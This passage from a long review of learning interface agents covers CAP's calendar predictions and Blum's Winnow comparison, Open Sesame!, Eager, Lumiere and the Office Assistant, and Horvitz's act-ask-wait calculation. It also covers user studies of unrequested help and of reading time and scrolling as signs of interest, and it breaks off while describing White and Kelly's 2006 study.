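CAP's accuracy fell when semesters changed and then recovered. Courses ended, seminars moved to other days, and a professor who had been free on Tuesday mornings might now be teaching, so rules that had been right for months became wrong within a week. Blum found similar dips at roughly the same points in the year with a more accurate learning method.

Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that an assistant of this kind is useful only if it learns faster than its user's habits change. CAP needed one to two months to learn, and large changes came about every four months, so it met the condition, but not by much. On those figures, it spent a quarter to half of each semester catching up. For someone whose work changed every six weeks, an assistant that learned at the same speed would rarely be up to date.

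Learning took this long partly because of the 180-meeting window. The data Blum used included 1,685 meetings from two years of Mitchell's calendar, or about 16 a week, so 180 meetings cover about 11 weeks. Two weeks into a new semester, more than 80% of the meetings in the window would still come from the old timetable. New meetings would become the majority in the sixth week, and the last old ones would drop out in the twelfth, about two-thirds of the way through a four-month semester.

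A shorter window would drop old habits faster but hold fewer examples of each kind of meeting. With a window of 60 meetings, the old timetable would drop out in under four weeks, but CAP would have only about four examples of a weekly meeting and at most one of a monthly meeting, too few to tell a habit from a coincidence. A longer window would hold more examples, but many would be out of date. CAP's designers chose 180 meetings by trying different values. The right length depends on how often a person's habits change and how often each kind of meeting recurs, so no single number suits every user, or even every meeting on one user's calendar.

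Keeping old rules made the window less of a limitation. CAP could keep using a good rule after the meetings it was learned from had left the window, whereas the MIT agent lost whatever it had learned from a case when it deleted the case. But CAP could learn a rule only if a single window contained enough examples, and an event that happens once a semester would seldom provide them.

A professor's preferences may stay the same when a new semester changes their schedule. If a department moves its seminar from Monday to Friday, the professor may still want to attend it and to keep mornings free for writing. CAP had no separate record of such preferences, so it had to relearn the week from new calendar entries. A person told about the new timetable could have updated most of the calendar in an afternoon. This is why Kozierok and Maes had wanted students to be able to warn the agent that their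 recent behavior would soon be a poor guide.

### Keeping the memory in smaller pieces

Blum showed that an agent could handle this kind of drift better without being told anything. He tested two methods, Weighted Majority and Winnow, on Mitchell's 1,685 meetings and 554 from a second user. Both methods combine the votes of many very simple predictors.

In Weighted Majority, each predictor uses two features of a meeting, such as the type of event and the position of the attendees. It finds the last five meetings with the same values for both features and predicts their most common outcome. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the method halves that weight each time the predictor is wrong.

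Winnow's predictors are narrower. Each one covers a single pair of values, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student". When both apply, it predicts the most common of the last five outcomes it has seen, and otherwise it abstains. Winnow halves a predictor's weight when it is wrong, and multiplies the weight by 3/2 when it is right but the overall vote is wrong. Blum found that rewarding predictors for every right answer made the results worse. The method works by finding predictors that are right when the others are wrong, and a predictor that only agrees with a correct majority adds nothing to the vote.

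The table gives the percentage of exact matches when all three methods used the features that CAP's designers selected. The CAP figures are so close to those for users A and B that both sets probably come from the same two people.

| Detail predicted | Mitchell: CAP | Mitchell: Weighted Majority | Mitchell: Winnow | Second user: CAP | Second user: Weighted Majority | Second user: Winnow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
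| Location | 64 | 70 | 75 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| Duration | 63 | 64 | 71 | 69 | 69 | 73 |
| Start time | 34 | 39 | 51 | 32 | 52 | 58 |
| Day of week | 50 | 56 | 57 | 37 | 43 | 47 |
| Average | 53 | 57 | 63 | 43 | 58 | 62 |

Winnow's lead over CAP is largest for the second user's locations, which it predicted correctly more than twice as often. It also improved on CAP by 17 points for Mitchell's start times and 26 for the second user's. These gains would not have been possible if exact matches had been rare only because users chose at random among equally good options, so a good part of CAP's error came from regularities it had failed to find.

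Winnow led partly because it learned after every meeting, while CAP learned only overnight. Blum ran a version of Winnow that updated only at the end of each day. Its average fell to 59% for Mitchell and 56% for the second user, still 6 and 13 points better than CAP. When he also fixed all the weights at 1, the averages dropped to 44% and 32%, well below CAP's. With fixed weights but updates after every meeting, the averages were 52% and 56%, so learning which predictors to rely on mattered most when the method could update only overnight.

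Blum attributed much of the success to where the methods stored past meetings. CAP had one window for the whole calendar, so frequent meetings crowded out rare ones. In Winnow, the predictor for a particular seminar stores that seminar's last five occurrences, however old they are. If the seminar moves from Monday to Friday, the predictor changes after three mistakes, because three Fridays then outnumber the two remaining Mondays. For a weekly seminar, that takes three weeks. CAP's window would have held about 11 of these seminars, so Fridays would not have outnumbered Mondays until the sixth week. For a seminar held only once a year, Winnow's predictor would still have last year's date and room.

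The experiments also suggest that the features useful for prediction stayed much the same from one semester to the next. Blum tried speeding up Weighted Majority by permanently discarding predictors whose weight had fallen far below the best one's. If a new semester had made different features important, the method might already have discarded the predictors it now needed. But it could discard many of them with almost no loss of accuracy. In predicting the day of the week for Mitchell's meetings, accuracy was 55.8% with no discarding and 55.4% when the method dropped every predictor with less than a ten-thousandth of the top weight. Accuracy fell to about 52% only with much more aggressive discarding.

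Blum concluded that the important features had stayed the same from one semester to the next, while the right prediction for each of their values had changed. For example, a seminar's name was always a good clue to its time, even though the time changed. An agent for a calendar like Mitchell's can therefore keep what it has learned about which features matter, and needs to relearn only what their values predict. We can't tell from two academics' calendars how often this holds for other people. It might fail for someone who changed jobs, since the features that mattered in the old job might be irrelevant in the new one.

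### Fewer predictions, fewer errors

An agent that is wrong half the time can still be useful if it can identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. CAP could decline to make a prediction when none of the matching rules had a good enough record. Raising this standard means CAP makes fewer predictions, but those it makes are more accurate. The two thresholds in the MIT agents rely on the same tradeoff.

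For user A, Mitchell and colleagues reported an accuracy of 52% at 99% coverage and 79% at 32% coverage. At those rates, if CAP filled in one detail for 99 out of 100 meetings, it would get about 51 right and 48 wrong. If it handled only the 32 it was most confident about and left the other 68 to the user, it would get about 25 right and 7 wrong.

The setting with more coverage adds 67 predictions, about 26 right and 41 wrong, an accuracy of 39%. When CAP only fills in a default, these predictions may still be worth making, because correcting a wrong default takes the user little more effort than typing the answer would have. If CAP books the meeting itself, a wrong answer can send several people to the wrong room. Acting on these 67 predictions would be worthwhile only if each correct booking saved at least 1.6 times as much trouble as each wrong one caused, and for most meetings a wrong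 booking probably causes more trouble than a correct one saves.

Winnow offered a better tradeoff. To measure its confidence, Blum had each predictor split its vote in proportion to the outcomes stored in its memory. Suppose a predictor with a weight of 3 has three Fridays and two Mondays stored. It gives 1.8 votes to Friday and 1.2 to Monday. If another predictor, with a weight of 1, has five Fridays stored, Friday gets 2.8 of the 4 votes, or 70%. An agent that requires 60% of the vote predicts Friday, while one that requires 80% leaves the choice to the user.

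With this method, Winnow predicted the duration of Mitchell's meetings with 86% accuracy at 50% coverage. CAP reached about 70% at the same coverage and never exceeded 74%, however selective it was. But Winnow's accuracy in predicting the days of Mitchell's meetings fell somewhat at the highest thresholds, and Blum could not explain why. Raising the threshold can therefore make predictions slightly worse, which is a good reason to check an agent's record at a given setting before relying on it.

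These scores also count each detail separately, but a meeting is booked correctly only if every detail is right. For Mitchell's calendar, CAP's accuracy was 50% for days, 34% for start times, 63% for durations and 64% for locations. If the errors were independent, CAP would get all four right for about 7 meetings in 100. They probably were not independent, but the figure could not exceed 34 in 100, because CAP got only 34% of start times right. Winnow's figures give about 15 in 100 on the same assumption of independence. Even these estimates are generous, because CAP used the day of the meeting to predict its start time, and a person at the keyboard had made sure the day was correct by then. An agent working alone would have had to use its own guess.

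Mitchell and colleagues concluded that CAP's rules were good enough to give advice but not to schedule all of a user's meetings autonomously. Their coverage figures support the claim about advice, as long as users can ignore the advice with almost no effort. CAP's users could, because the advice appeared in a box they had to fill in anyway.

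## Open Sesame!, the Office Assistant and help nobody asked for

CAP could put its suggestions in boxes, but an agent that watches everything a person does on a computer has no such place for them. When it detects a repeated pattern, it has to judge whether the person would want the computer to take over, and whether that is likely enough to justify interrupting them.

### Two suggestions in 129

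Charles River Analytics released Open Sesame!, a program for the Apple Macintosh, in 1993. Its developers described it in *Learn sesame a learning agent engine* as the world's first commercial learning agent for a user interface. NASA, whose funding had helped them, published an account of how it worked. The program used a neural network to find repeated patterns in events such as opening a folder or quitting an application. When it found a pattern that the user had not yet automated, it offered to carry out the actions itself and waited for approval. According to Ruvini and Dony in *Learning Users' Habits to Automate Repetitive Tasks*, it could offer to open or close files and applications, empty the trash, or rebuild the desktop.

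In Hoyle and Lueg's 1997 study of the program, users followed 2 of its 129 suggestions (1.6%), according to Middleton's survey. The survey doesn't give the number of users or the length of the trial, so the figure may reflect very few people. The developers got a better impression from two years of customer feedback. Customers generally approved of many design choices but liked others less, and their comments led to a redesigned second version. Both accounts can be true, since a customer may like how a program makes suggestions and still decline nearly all of them.

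Middleton attributes the low figure to the fact that patterns of action do not carry over well from one situation to another. For example, someone preparing a budget might open the same spreadsheet after reading their mail every morning for two weeks. By the time a program has seen enough of this pattern to offer help, the budget may be nearly finished. Lueg, in *Social Filtering and Social Reality*, made a similar argument about people reading online discussions. A reader may skip an interesting discussion for lack of time, so skipping it is only weak evidence about the reader's interests to anyone who doesn't know the circumstances.

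Even when a habit lasts, the user may prefer to keep doing it by hand. Someone who empties the trash every Friday may look through it first for files they still need. A log of events would include the emptying but not this check, so automating the habit would remove the check too. Accepting an offer from Open Sesame! also approved an action for the future, while accepting one of CAP's defaults settled only one detail of one meeting.

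### Finishing a task already under way

A pattern is much better evidence of what someone wants when they are in the middle of a repetitive job. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) described an assistant built at Apple for HyperCard, a program that stored information on stacks of electronic cards. The assistant looked for repeated sequences of actions. In Cypher's example, a user copies the subject line from one mail message and later does the same with the next. Eager takes the second copy as the start of a second round and checks whether each following step matches its counterpart in the first.

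Eager needed some knowledge of HyperCard to match steps. The first subject was words two to three of its line, and the second was words two to five. But Eager also got the number of words in each line from HyperCard, which showed that both selections ran from the second word to the last. *It's the Content, Silly!* (Birnbaum, 1997) argued that even very simple algorithms can be useful if they have a reasonable representation of the task, and Eager is a good example.

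When Eager found a loop, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green whatever it predicted the user would select next. The user could keep working by hand and check whether the predictions were right. Clicking the icon made Eager finish the job.

Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each and told them nothing about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method partway through. Six of the seven clicked Eager's icon, but all seven were uncomfortable giving up control when it took over. Eager did far better than Open Sesame! on next-action prediction and acceptance, but neither measure would have shown this discomfort.

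In response, Cypher had Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to change, and added a mode that paused for confirmation before each step. Eager had also sometimes appeared after detecting a trivial pattern, so Cypher made it wait for two complete rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple.

The highlighting was an imperfect safeguard. Three participants clicked the icon as soon as they saw it, without using the green items to check what Eager had learned. Highlighting the next step also cannot show where a loop will end. Cypher pointed out that a user who expected a program to delete every document in a folder would be shocked to see it delete every document on the disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the smallest structure that contained the items, such as one stack of cards.

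Eager could make safe inferences partly because it dealt only with consecutive repetitions. Ruvini and Dony noted that people often do other things between repetitions. Their assistant, APE, watched programmers at work and learned in which situations a programmer tended to begin a repetitive task and, separately, which task went with which situation. If the current situation matched none of those situations, APE offered nothing. Otherwise it listed its suggestions in a side window that the programmer could ignore.

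In one of Ruvini and Dony's examples, a single click on a suggestion replaces seven actions. In another, a programmer backs up the same piece of code for two shapes in a graphics program, doing other work in between, and APE infers that the programmer intends to do the same for every shape in the category. APE still learned when to make suggestions from when people had performed tasks, which may differ from when they wanted help with them. This was less serious because the suggestions appeared in a side window, where an unwanted one caused little disruption.

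### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to estimate directly whether a person wanted help. Their Lumiere project, described in a 1998 paper, used a Bayesian network, a model that revises the probabilities of possible explanations as evidence arrives. The explanations were goals that someone using a program such as Excel might have. The evidence included the person's recent actions, the state of the document, any words they had typed into a request for help, and a profile of their skills. Lumiere also calculated the probability that the person needed help at all.

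Before building it, the researchers had human experts try the same job by watching a user's screen from elsewhere and sending advice. The experts could often work out what someone was doing, but they were uncertain, and their mistakes caused problems for users, who took poor advice seriously and began to experiment with the features it mentioned. The experts then took this behavior as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly. The MIT meeting agent had the same weakness when it stored an accepted suggestion as if the user had made the decision unprompted.

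Microsoft used part of this research in the Office Assistant, the animated character that came with Office 97 and usually appeared as a paper clip. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it applied Bayesian methods mainly to questions that users typed. It kept no lasting profile of a user's skills, considered only a few recent actions, and used fairly simple rules to offer tips. It also left out the part of Lumiere that weighed the likely benefit of an interruption against the disturbance to the user.

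Reviewers were hostile from the start. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) called the Assistant a sequel to Microsoft Bob, an almost universally derided 1995 package with cartoon helpers. Years later, in *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko asked students at the Georgia Institute of Technology about the paper clip. All of them knew it, and they most often called it "annoying". One compared it to a stalker, and others complained that it appeared at the wrong times or made them stop work to click on it.

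*An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance* (Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone, 2004) reports further interviews, in which people disliked several things about the Assistant. Some objected to a dialog box that covered their tools and had to be dealt with before they could continue. A few liked the Assistant once they had replaced the paper clip with a cat or a dog, although one of them kept the cat only for amusement. These complaints concern the timing, the form of the interruption and the character itself, as well as the quality of the guesses. The Assistant's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether Lumiere's full method would have worked.

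### Choosing whether to act, ask or wait

Horvitz set out the missing calculation in a 1999 paper on interfaces in which both the user and the computer can take the initiative. His example was LookOut, which helped people schedule meetings from messages in Microsoft Outlook. Schiaffino and Amandi (2005) explain in *Personalizing user–agent interaction* that LookOut estimated the probability that the user had a particular goal, then compared the expected value of going ahead, asking the user about their intentions, and waiting for the user to call on it.

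Suppose a message may contain an invitation, and *p* is the probability that its reader wants help putting a meeting in the calendar. In the invented values below, acting without being asked is useful if the reader wants help and harmful otherwise. Asking first is a little less useful in the first case and much less harmful in the second.

| Option | Reader wants the help | Reader does not |
|---|---|---|
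| Act | +10 | −20 |
| Ask | +7 | −3 |
| Do nothing | −2 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is its value in each case multiplied by the probability of that case:

- acting: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- asking: 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 3
- doing nothing: −2*p*

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 10*p* − 3 = −2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Acting and asking are equally good when 30*p* − 20 = 10*p* − 3, which gives *p* = 0.85. The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.85, and act above 0.85. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* exceeded 0.625. Being able to ask makes the agent more cautious about acting, because it can find out what the user wants with less risk.

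The upper limit rises with the harm a mistake would do. If an unwanted action does *L* units of harm and the other values stay the same, the limit is 1 − 3/*L*. It is 0.85 when *L* is 20, 0.94 when *L* is 50, and 0.985 when *L* is 200. The lower limit stays at 0.25 because it concerns only whether to ask.

The harm done by an unwanted question affects both limits. If the reader is concentrating hard, that harm might be 9 instead of 3. The lower limit then rises to 0.5, so the agent asks less often, but the upper limit falls to 0.79, so it also acts without permission more often. A busy person might welcome fewer questions but resent the extra actions. To keep the upper limit at 0.85, the designer would have to raise the harm assigned to a mistake from 20 to 26, on the grounds that mistakes also do more harm when someone is busy.

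The result looks like the two thresholds that users set in the MIT agents, but Horvitz's rule derives its thresholds from the benefits and harms in each situation. The MIT agents also based their confidence on the similarity of past cases, while Horvitz's *p* is the probability that the user has a goal the agent could serve. A program might estimate a 99% chance that someone will empty the trash on Friday and, with good reason, only a 2% chance that they want the program to do it for them.

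If 2 in 129 is roughly the chance that a user wanted what Open Sesame! offered, the values above give an expected loss of about 2.8 for each suggestion, compared with 0.03 for staying silent. At that rate, suggestions would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a wanted one were more than 63 times the harm of an unwanted one. The 2-in-129 estimate is rough, since a user may decline an offer and still have the goal, but no plausible correction would bring the probability near 0.25.

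Someone has to supply the values, however, and Schiaffino and Amandi saw this as the main weakness. LookOut used defaults that users could change, and in other systems an expert set the values. Schiaffino and Amandi objected that neither source shows how a particular user wants to deal with the agent in different contexts. Xiao and colleagues added in 2004 that Horvitz's guidelines for balancing help against disruption rested on intuition, and that nobody had tested them. The calculation is sound if the numbers are right, but a wrong value can do as much damage as a wrong probability.

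### Shneiderman and Maes on control

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated whether people should delegate tasks to such programs. Shneiderman favored direct manipulation, in which users carry out each step themselves. He argued that people want to predict what a computer will do and enjoy a sense of accomplishment when they are in charge. They also need to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent declines a client's meeting, for example, its user has to apologize for a decision the agent made.

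Programs that learn are especially hard to predict. A menu command does the same thing next month as it does today, but a learning agent may treat the same message differently because of what its user did in between. Even if the agent has improved, the user will find it harder to anticipate.

Maes answered, as she had since 1993, that direct manipulation demanded too much of people and that they could hand control to agents gradually. She also stressed that agents would add to direct manipulation without replacing it.

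The disagreement was narrower than it first appeared. Middleton describes Shneiderman as accepting a combination of the two approaches, provided that users understand their agents and can control them directly. The remaining dispute was over whether users gain that understanding through gradual experience. Experience can teach them how an agent handles common cases, but much less about how it handles a rare case or a change of circumstances, where a mistake may do the most harm.

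Eager supports both Shneiderman and Maes. Its users were uneasy about handing over a task, even one that the program had correctly identified, as Shneiderman would have predicted. Cypher's remedy, a mode that asked for confirmation at each step, is close to what Maes recommended. Cypher had not yet tested whether the remedy worked, and a test with seven first-time users cannot show how they would feel about the program after a month.

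### When the suggestions are good

In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao and colleagues tested whether people object to unrequested help in itself or only to bad help. They gave 49 students an unfamiliar text editor that worked entirely through key combinations, and asked them to make prescribed changes to a document. One group had a printed manual. Another could ask questions aloud to an animated face, which answered in a synthetic voice. A third group had the same assistant, but it also volunteered advice.

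A researcher in the next room secretly controlled the assistant. The rules let the assistant volunteer help with only five commands, at most once each, and only if the student had neither used the command nor asked about it. For example, it would tell a student which keys pasted text just after the student had copied a passage.

The extra help made no clear difference to performance. Students took an average of 874 seconds with the assistant that made suggestions, 869 with the one that only answered questions, and 805 with the manual. Differences in the number of commands they used and remembered were also too small to distinguish from chance. But the groups were small and the students varied a lot, so based on the published figures, the assistant that made suggestions could have made students anywhere from about a minute and a half faster to nearly four minutes slower than the manual did.

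Opinions of the suggestions were much clearer. Of the 15 students who received them, 12 reacted favorably, and the group strongly agreed that the advice was well timed. Among the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding suggestions. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the second group was thinking of the paper clip. If so, what people say they want from an agent before trying it may reflect the last agent they used. An interview or a settings page would record their refusal as a preference, even though trying the suggestions might have changed their minds.

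The experiment removed the hardest part of the problem, though. The researchers had chosen the changes students were to make, so the person controlling the assistant knew everyone's goal. The results show that people can welcome interruptions when *p* is close to 1, but Open Sesame! had to infer that probability from clicks and keystrokes.

In their 2004 experiment, Xiao and colleagues divided 51 students into five groups, gave them an editor with 30 commands, and made the assistant less competent for some groups. In one group, half of the volunteered suggestions were irrelevant. These students rated the suggestions 4.2 out of 7 for usefulness, against 4.6 in the group with a fully competent assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. In another group, half of the answers to direct questions were wrong. These students rated the answers 4.6, clearly below the 6.4 from the group with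 the competent assistant.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that people are more forgiving of a bad suggestion than of a bad answer, because they do not expect suggestions always to be right. This is plausible, but with about ten students in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop of as much as two points in the rating due to irrelevant suggestions. The assistant also spoke its suggestions, so students could ignore them and keep typing. People might be less patient if they had to close a box after each suggestion.

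Of the 31 students who received only suggestions that the researchers considered relevant, nine thought some were irrelevant. Four of the nine said that the advice came too late, after they had already done the job the long way. An agent that waits for more evidence will make fewer wrong guesses, but its help may come too late to be useful.

One further group had both the competent assistant and a help screen that listed every command, an arrangement that both Shneiderman and Maes could have accepted. These students did best, using 519 commands on average, while the other groups averaged between 843 and 972. Xiao and colleagues credited the freedom to choose a preferred kind of help. Three of the ten students used only the assistant, three used only the screen, and four used both, with little difference in performance. The samples are too small to rule out the simpler explanation that seeing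 all 30 commands listed together helped people find the efficient ones.

Other experiments that Xiao and colleagues cite suggest that the task and the manner of helping matter a great deal. A program called COACH gave unrequested advice to people learning the programming language Lisp, and they wrote five times as many functions as people who used it without the advice. But Rickenberg and Reeves found that a character that appeared to monitor people made them more anxious and more prone to mistakes than one that ignored them, which is a concern for agents that learn by watching their users.

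People also differ in how much interruption they accept. In Schiaffino and Amandi's survey, 76% would tolerate an interruption only if the reason was important and relevant to them, 14% would not tolerate one at all, and 10% did not mind. The calendar agent in *Personalizing user–agent interaction* therefore recorded how users reacted to its help as well as what they did with their meetings. If it warned a user that two meetings overlapped and the user asked for another time, it counted the warning as a failure. After several such replies, it would suggest a time for similar clashes. If the same user simply acknowledged warnings about clashes with the boss's meetings, it would continue to give only warnings for those clashes.

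Schiaffino and Amandi tested this agent with 30 calendar users, half of whom had a version without the new learning method. The version that learned from reactions gave the expected kind of help more often, and it improved over the sessions. This is better evidence than their later comparison on constructed data, because real users judged the help as they received it. But the average share of correct choices stayed at or below 70%. A 30% error rate is tolerable for warnings and suggestions, but it is twice the 15% that the worked example allows for acting unasked.

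## Reading time and scrolling compared with what readers said

Schiaffino and Amandi's calendar agent learned from how users answered its warnings. People reading news or browsing the web rarely give a program such direct feedback, so it has to learn from weaker evidence, mainly how long a page stays open and whether the reader scrolls. Between 1994 and 2006, several research groups tested this evidence by comparing people's behavior on a page with their judgments of it. Reading time and scrolling matched those judgments fairly well when people read news or browsed freely, but much less well when they searched or worked on their own tasks.

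### News readers

Morita and Shinoda proposed using reading time as feedback in 1994. In their test, which Kelly and Teevan describe, eight people had to read every article posted to their online discussion groups on Usenet for six weeks and rate how interesting each one was. They read about 8,000 articles and spent longer on the ones they rated as interesting. An article's length and readability had very little to do with how long they spent on it. Saving an article, copying it or posting a reply was unrelated to interest, which is surprising because these actions take more effort than leaving an article on the screen.

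Morita and Shinoda then found that the best reading-time cutoff for picking out interesting articles was 20 seconds. Of the articles it selected, 70% were interesting, but these made up only 30% of all the interesting articles.

A rule like this can give a news filter examples of what someone likes. According to Oard and Kim, a simulated filter did better when it treated articles read for more than 20 seconds as relevant than when it used the readers' own ratings. But the rule can't identify what someone dislikes, because readers spent less time than the cutoff on most of the interesting articles.

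The participants were also told to do nothing else while reading, which ruled out fetching a coffee or checking email with an article open. Sakagami and Kamba, in *Learning Personal Preferences on Online Newspaper Articles from User Behaviors* (1997), objected that the method was not practical enough because calls and messages constantly interrupt people in ordinary life.

*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) tested reading time in a more natural setting. The GroupLens system used the ratings of some Usenet readers to predict which articles others would like. In a seven-week public trial, 250 volunteers registered to use modified versions of ordinary news-reading programs and submitted 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. People who spent a long time on an article were more likely to rate it highly. Oard and Kim report that recommendations based on reading time could be nearly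 as accurate as those based on ratings. Interruptions may have mattered less here because GroupLens combined evidence from many readers, so one person's interruption had little effect on a recommendation.

Sakagami and Kamba at NEC recorded actions instead of time. In their online newspaper, Anatagonomy, a reader could scroll through an article or enlarge it in a separate window. Thirteen people read 30 articles from one day's news and graded each from A to E, which Sakagami and Kamba converted to 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 points. Twelve people scrolled through at least some articles, and all twelve gave those a higher average grade than the day's articles as a whole. The five people who enlarged any articles also gave those a higher average grade.

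If scrolling had nothing to do with interest, all twelve people would differ in the same direction only about once in 2,000 trials. But the size of the difference varied widely. One person scrolled through three articles and gave all three an A, 57 points above that person's overall average. Another scrolled through seven and graded them less than two points above average. A third scrolled through 25 of the 30, so scrolling could do little to distinguish one article from another, and a fourth never scrolled.

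Sakagami and Kamba then had Anatagonomy learn from 15 people for six days, with about 30 articles a day. Five of them scored every article by hand. For another five, the program added 10 points to an article's score if they scrolled through it and 10 if they enlarged it, and subtracted 10 if they did neither. The last five used a version with 30 points instead of 10.

The hand-scored version learned to rank new articles much as its readers did, and its performance nearly stabilized within three days. The 10-point version improved mostly on the first day and never became as accurate as the hand-scored one. The 30-point version did not work at all because it overestimated how many topics interested its readers. Both automatic versions recorded the same kinds of action, so the outcome depended on how much weight the designers gave a scroll.

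### Browsing the wider web

Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001), in *Implicit Interest Indicators*, extended the comparison to web pages of any kind. They built a browser that recorded time, scrolling, mouse movement and clicks, and more than 80 people used it to view over 2,500 pages. Kelly and Teevan explain that the participants were students who browsed freely for 20 to 30 minutes and rated pages just before closing them.

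Time on the page and the total amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings. Mouse clicks did not, and neither did any single method of scrolling, such as using the keyboard. Total scrolling may have correlated better because people scroll in different ways. Clicks are harder to interpret because a reader may follow a link whether the page was interesting or not what they wanted.

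A smaller experiment gave almost the opposite result. Five students each browsed for seven to ten hours over about four weeks. The number of clicks tracked the ratings of four students, while time on the page tracked the ratings of only one. Five people are too few to overturn a result from 80, but an indicator that fails across a group may still work for some of its members, though not necessarily well. For one of the five students, a formula that combined clicks, typing and text highlighting accounted for only 15% of the variation in ratings.

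Claypool and colleagues pointed out that stopping to enter ratings can change how people browse. Their own participants had to do this, so some of the recorded behavior may have been unusual. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* also relied on requests for ratings, but collected its data in a workplace. It too found that behavior was associated with stated satisfaction. Its best models for individual pages combined time with other evidence, such as which search results people had clicked.

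Scrolling may mean something different on a phone, where people have to scroll through almost any page to see most of it. *Revisiting Interest Indicators Derived from Web Reading Behavior for Implicit User Modeling* (2022) noted that none of the earlier approaches it reviewed had explicitly included mobile browsers.

### Searching and working

In *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), Kelly and Belkin tried to repeat Morita and Shinoda's finding with people searching for information. They used records from an earlier experiment at Rutgers University, in which participants had a limited time to find and save documents on assigned topics. Six people had opened 561 documents and saved 240 of them. Kelly and Belkin treated saving a document as a judgment that it was relevant.

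People spent an average of 27.6 seconds on documents they saved and 25.6 seconds on those they did not. They scrolled an average of 4.4 times in saved documents and 4.2 times in unsaved ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even if the two-second difference were real, it would be useless for judging a single document, because the times had a standard deviation of about 25 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, people would spend longer on a randomly chosen saved document than on a randomly chosen unsaved one only about 52% of the time.

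Saving was an imperfect measure of relevance. The participants had to find documents that covered different aspects of a topic, so someone might read a relevant document carefully but not save it because it repeated an earlier one. Time pressure may also have shortened every visit. Kelly and Belkin suspected that the artificial, unfamiliar topics also affected the results, since Usenet readers had presumably chosen groups that interested them.

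Their next study, *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), avoided most of these problems. Seven doctoral students received laptops and used them for their own purposes for a fourteen-week semester, while software recorded what they did. Each student listed between 6 and 33 tasks of their own, ranging from writing a dissertation to buying a mandolin. Once a week, they matched some of the pages they had visited to these tasks and rated each page's usefulness for its task on a seven-point scale. They rated about 4,800 pages in all.

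Kelly and Belkin found a statistically significant relation between display time and usefulness for only one of the seven students. Display times differed between tasks for five of them. One student, for example, kept news pages open significantly longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than job-search pages.

Display time showed no clear relation with usefulness, even for two students who gave varied ratings and had hundreds of timed pages. For three others, the data could hardly have shown one, because two gave very similar ratings (a standard deviation of 0.8 points) and the third had fewer than 100 pages with a reliable time.

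### Two clocks that disagreed

Kelly and Belkin had planned to take all their times from the laptops, but the recording software kept failing. They considered filling the gaps with times from a proxy, a server that handled each request for a web page. For the 2,776 pages with times from both sources, the correlation between the two was 0.013, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They therefore discarded the proxy times and analyzed only the laptop times, which made up 58% of the data.

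The two sources probably differed because they recorded different events. Suppose a student reads a page for 20 seconds, writes in a word processor for ten minutes, and then opens another page. The laptop software records the switch to the word processor, so it counts 20 seconds for the first page. The proxy handles only page requests, so its records suggest the student spent ten minutes and 20 seconds on that page.

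A website that estimates reading time from the gaps between requests can make the same mistake. Morita and Shinoda largely avoided it by telling participants to do nothing but read.

### What ninety seconds can mean

More accurate timing would not remove every disagreement between the studies, because they also differed in how pages were selected. Morita and Shinoda's participants had to open every article, including those they would normally have skipped, so reading time could separate quick dismissals from real reading. The doctoral students had already decided that each page was worth opening, so they had fewer useless pages to dismiss. Their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7.

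The studies also used different questions. Someone who finds an article interesting will usually want to keep reading it, but a weather forecast can be useful after five seconds of reading. Similarly, in an experiment with journal articles described by Oard and Kim, every document that people printed was relevant, but they had read many of them only briefly on the screen, perhaps because they planned to read the paper copy. A rule based on reading time would have rejected some of the documents they wanted most.

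Long visits can be a bad sign, but they can also be good evidence of interest. Suppose Ana, the invented employee with the crowded Fridays, finds 30% of news stories interesting. She spends at least 90 seconds on 40% of the interesting stories and on 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 stories, she would make long visits to 120 interesting ones and 35 uninteresting ones. So if she spends at least 90 seconds on a story, the chance that it interested her rises from 30% to 77%.

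Ana also opens help pages when her software goes wrong, and half of them solve her problem. She usually finds the solution quickly, so she spends 90 seconds or more on only 10% of the pages that help. She spends that long on 40% of the pages that don't help, rereading instructions that don't match what she sees on her screen. Out of 1,000 help pages, she makes 50 long visits to useful pages and 200 to useless ones. For help pages, then, the same 90 seconds lowers the chance that the page was useful from 50% to 20%.

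If an agent pools all 2,000 pages, 170 of the 405 long visits, or 42%, were to good pages. That is close to the 40% of all pages that were good, so the length of a visit seems almost useless for identifying good pages, but only because pooling averages two strong and opposite relations.

This kind of cancellation could explain why Kelly and Belkin found so little. They tested whether the relation between time and usefulness changed from task to task, and found no significant change for any student. But their test could easily have missed one. The student with the most tasks had 518 timed pages to cover 231 combinations of task and rating, or about two pages for each. Their data show that people spend different amounts of time on different tasks, but not that longer visits go with more useful pages in some tasks and less useful pages in others.

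### Adjusting for the task or the person

If display time depends on both the task and the person, adjusting for either should make it more informative. White and Kelly tested this on the same seven students' records in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance* (2006). They sorted the students' tasks into nine groups, such as news and weather, shopping, teaching and travel, and wrote a program that used display time to improve searches.

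The program began with a short query made from a student's own task labels. If the student had kept a page open for at least a set time, the program treated that page as relevant. Each time this happened, it used all the pages treated as relevant so far to choose six words to add to the query. White and Kelly then counted how many of the top ten results the student had rated highly.

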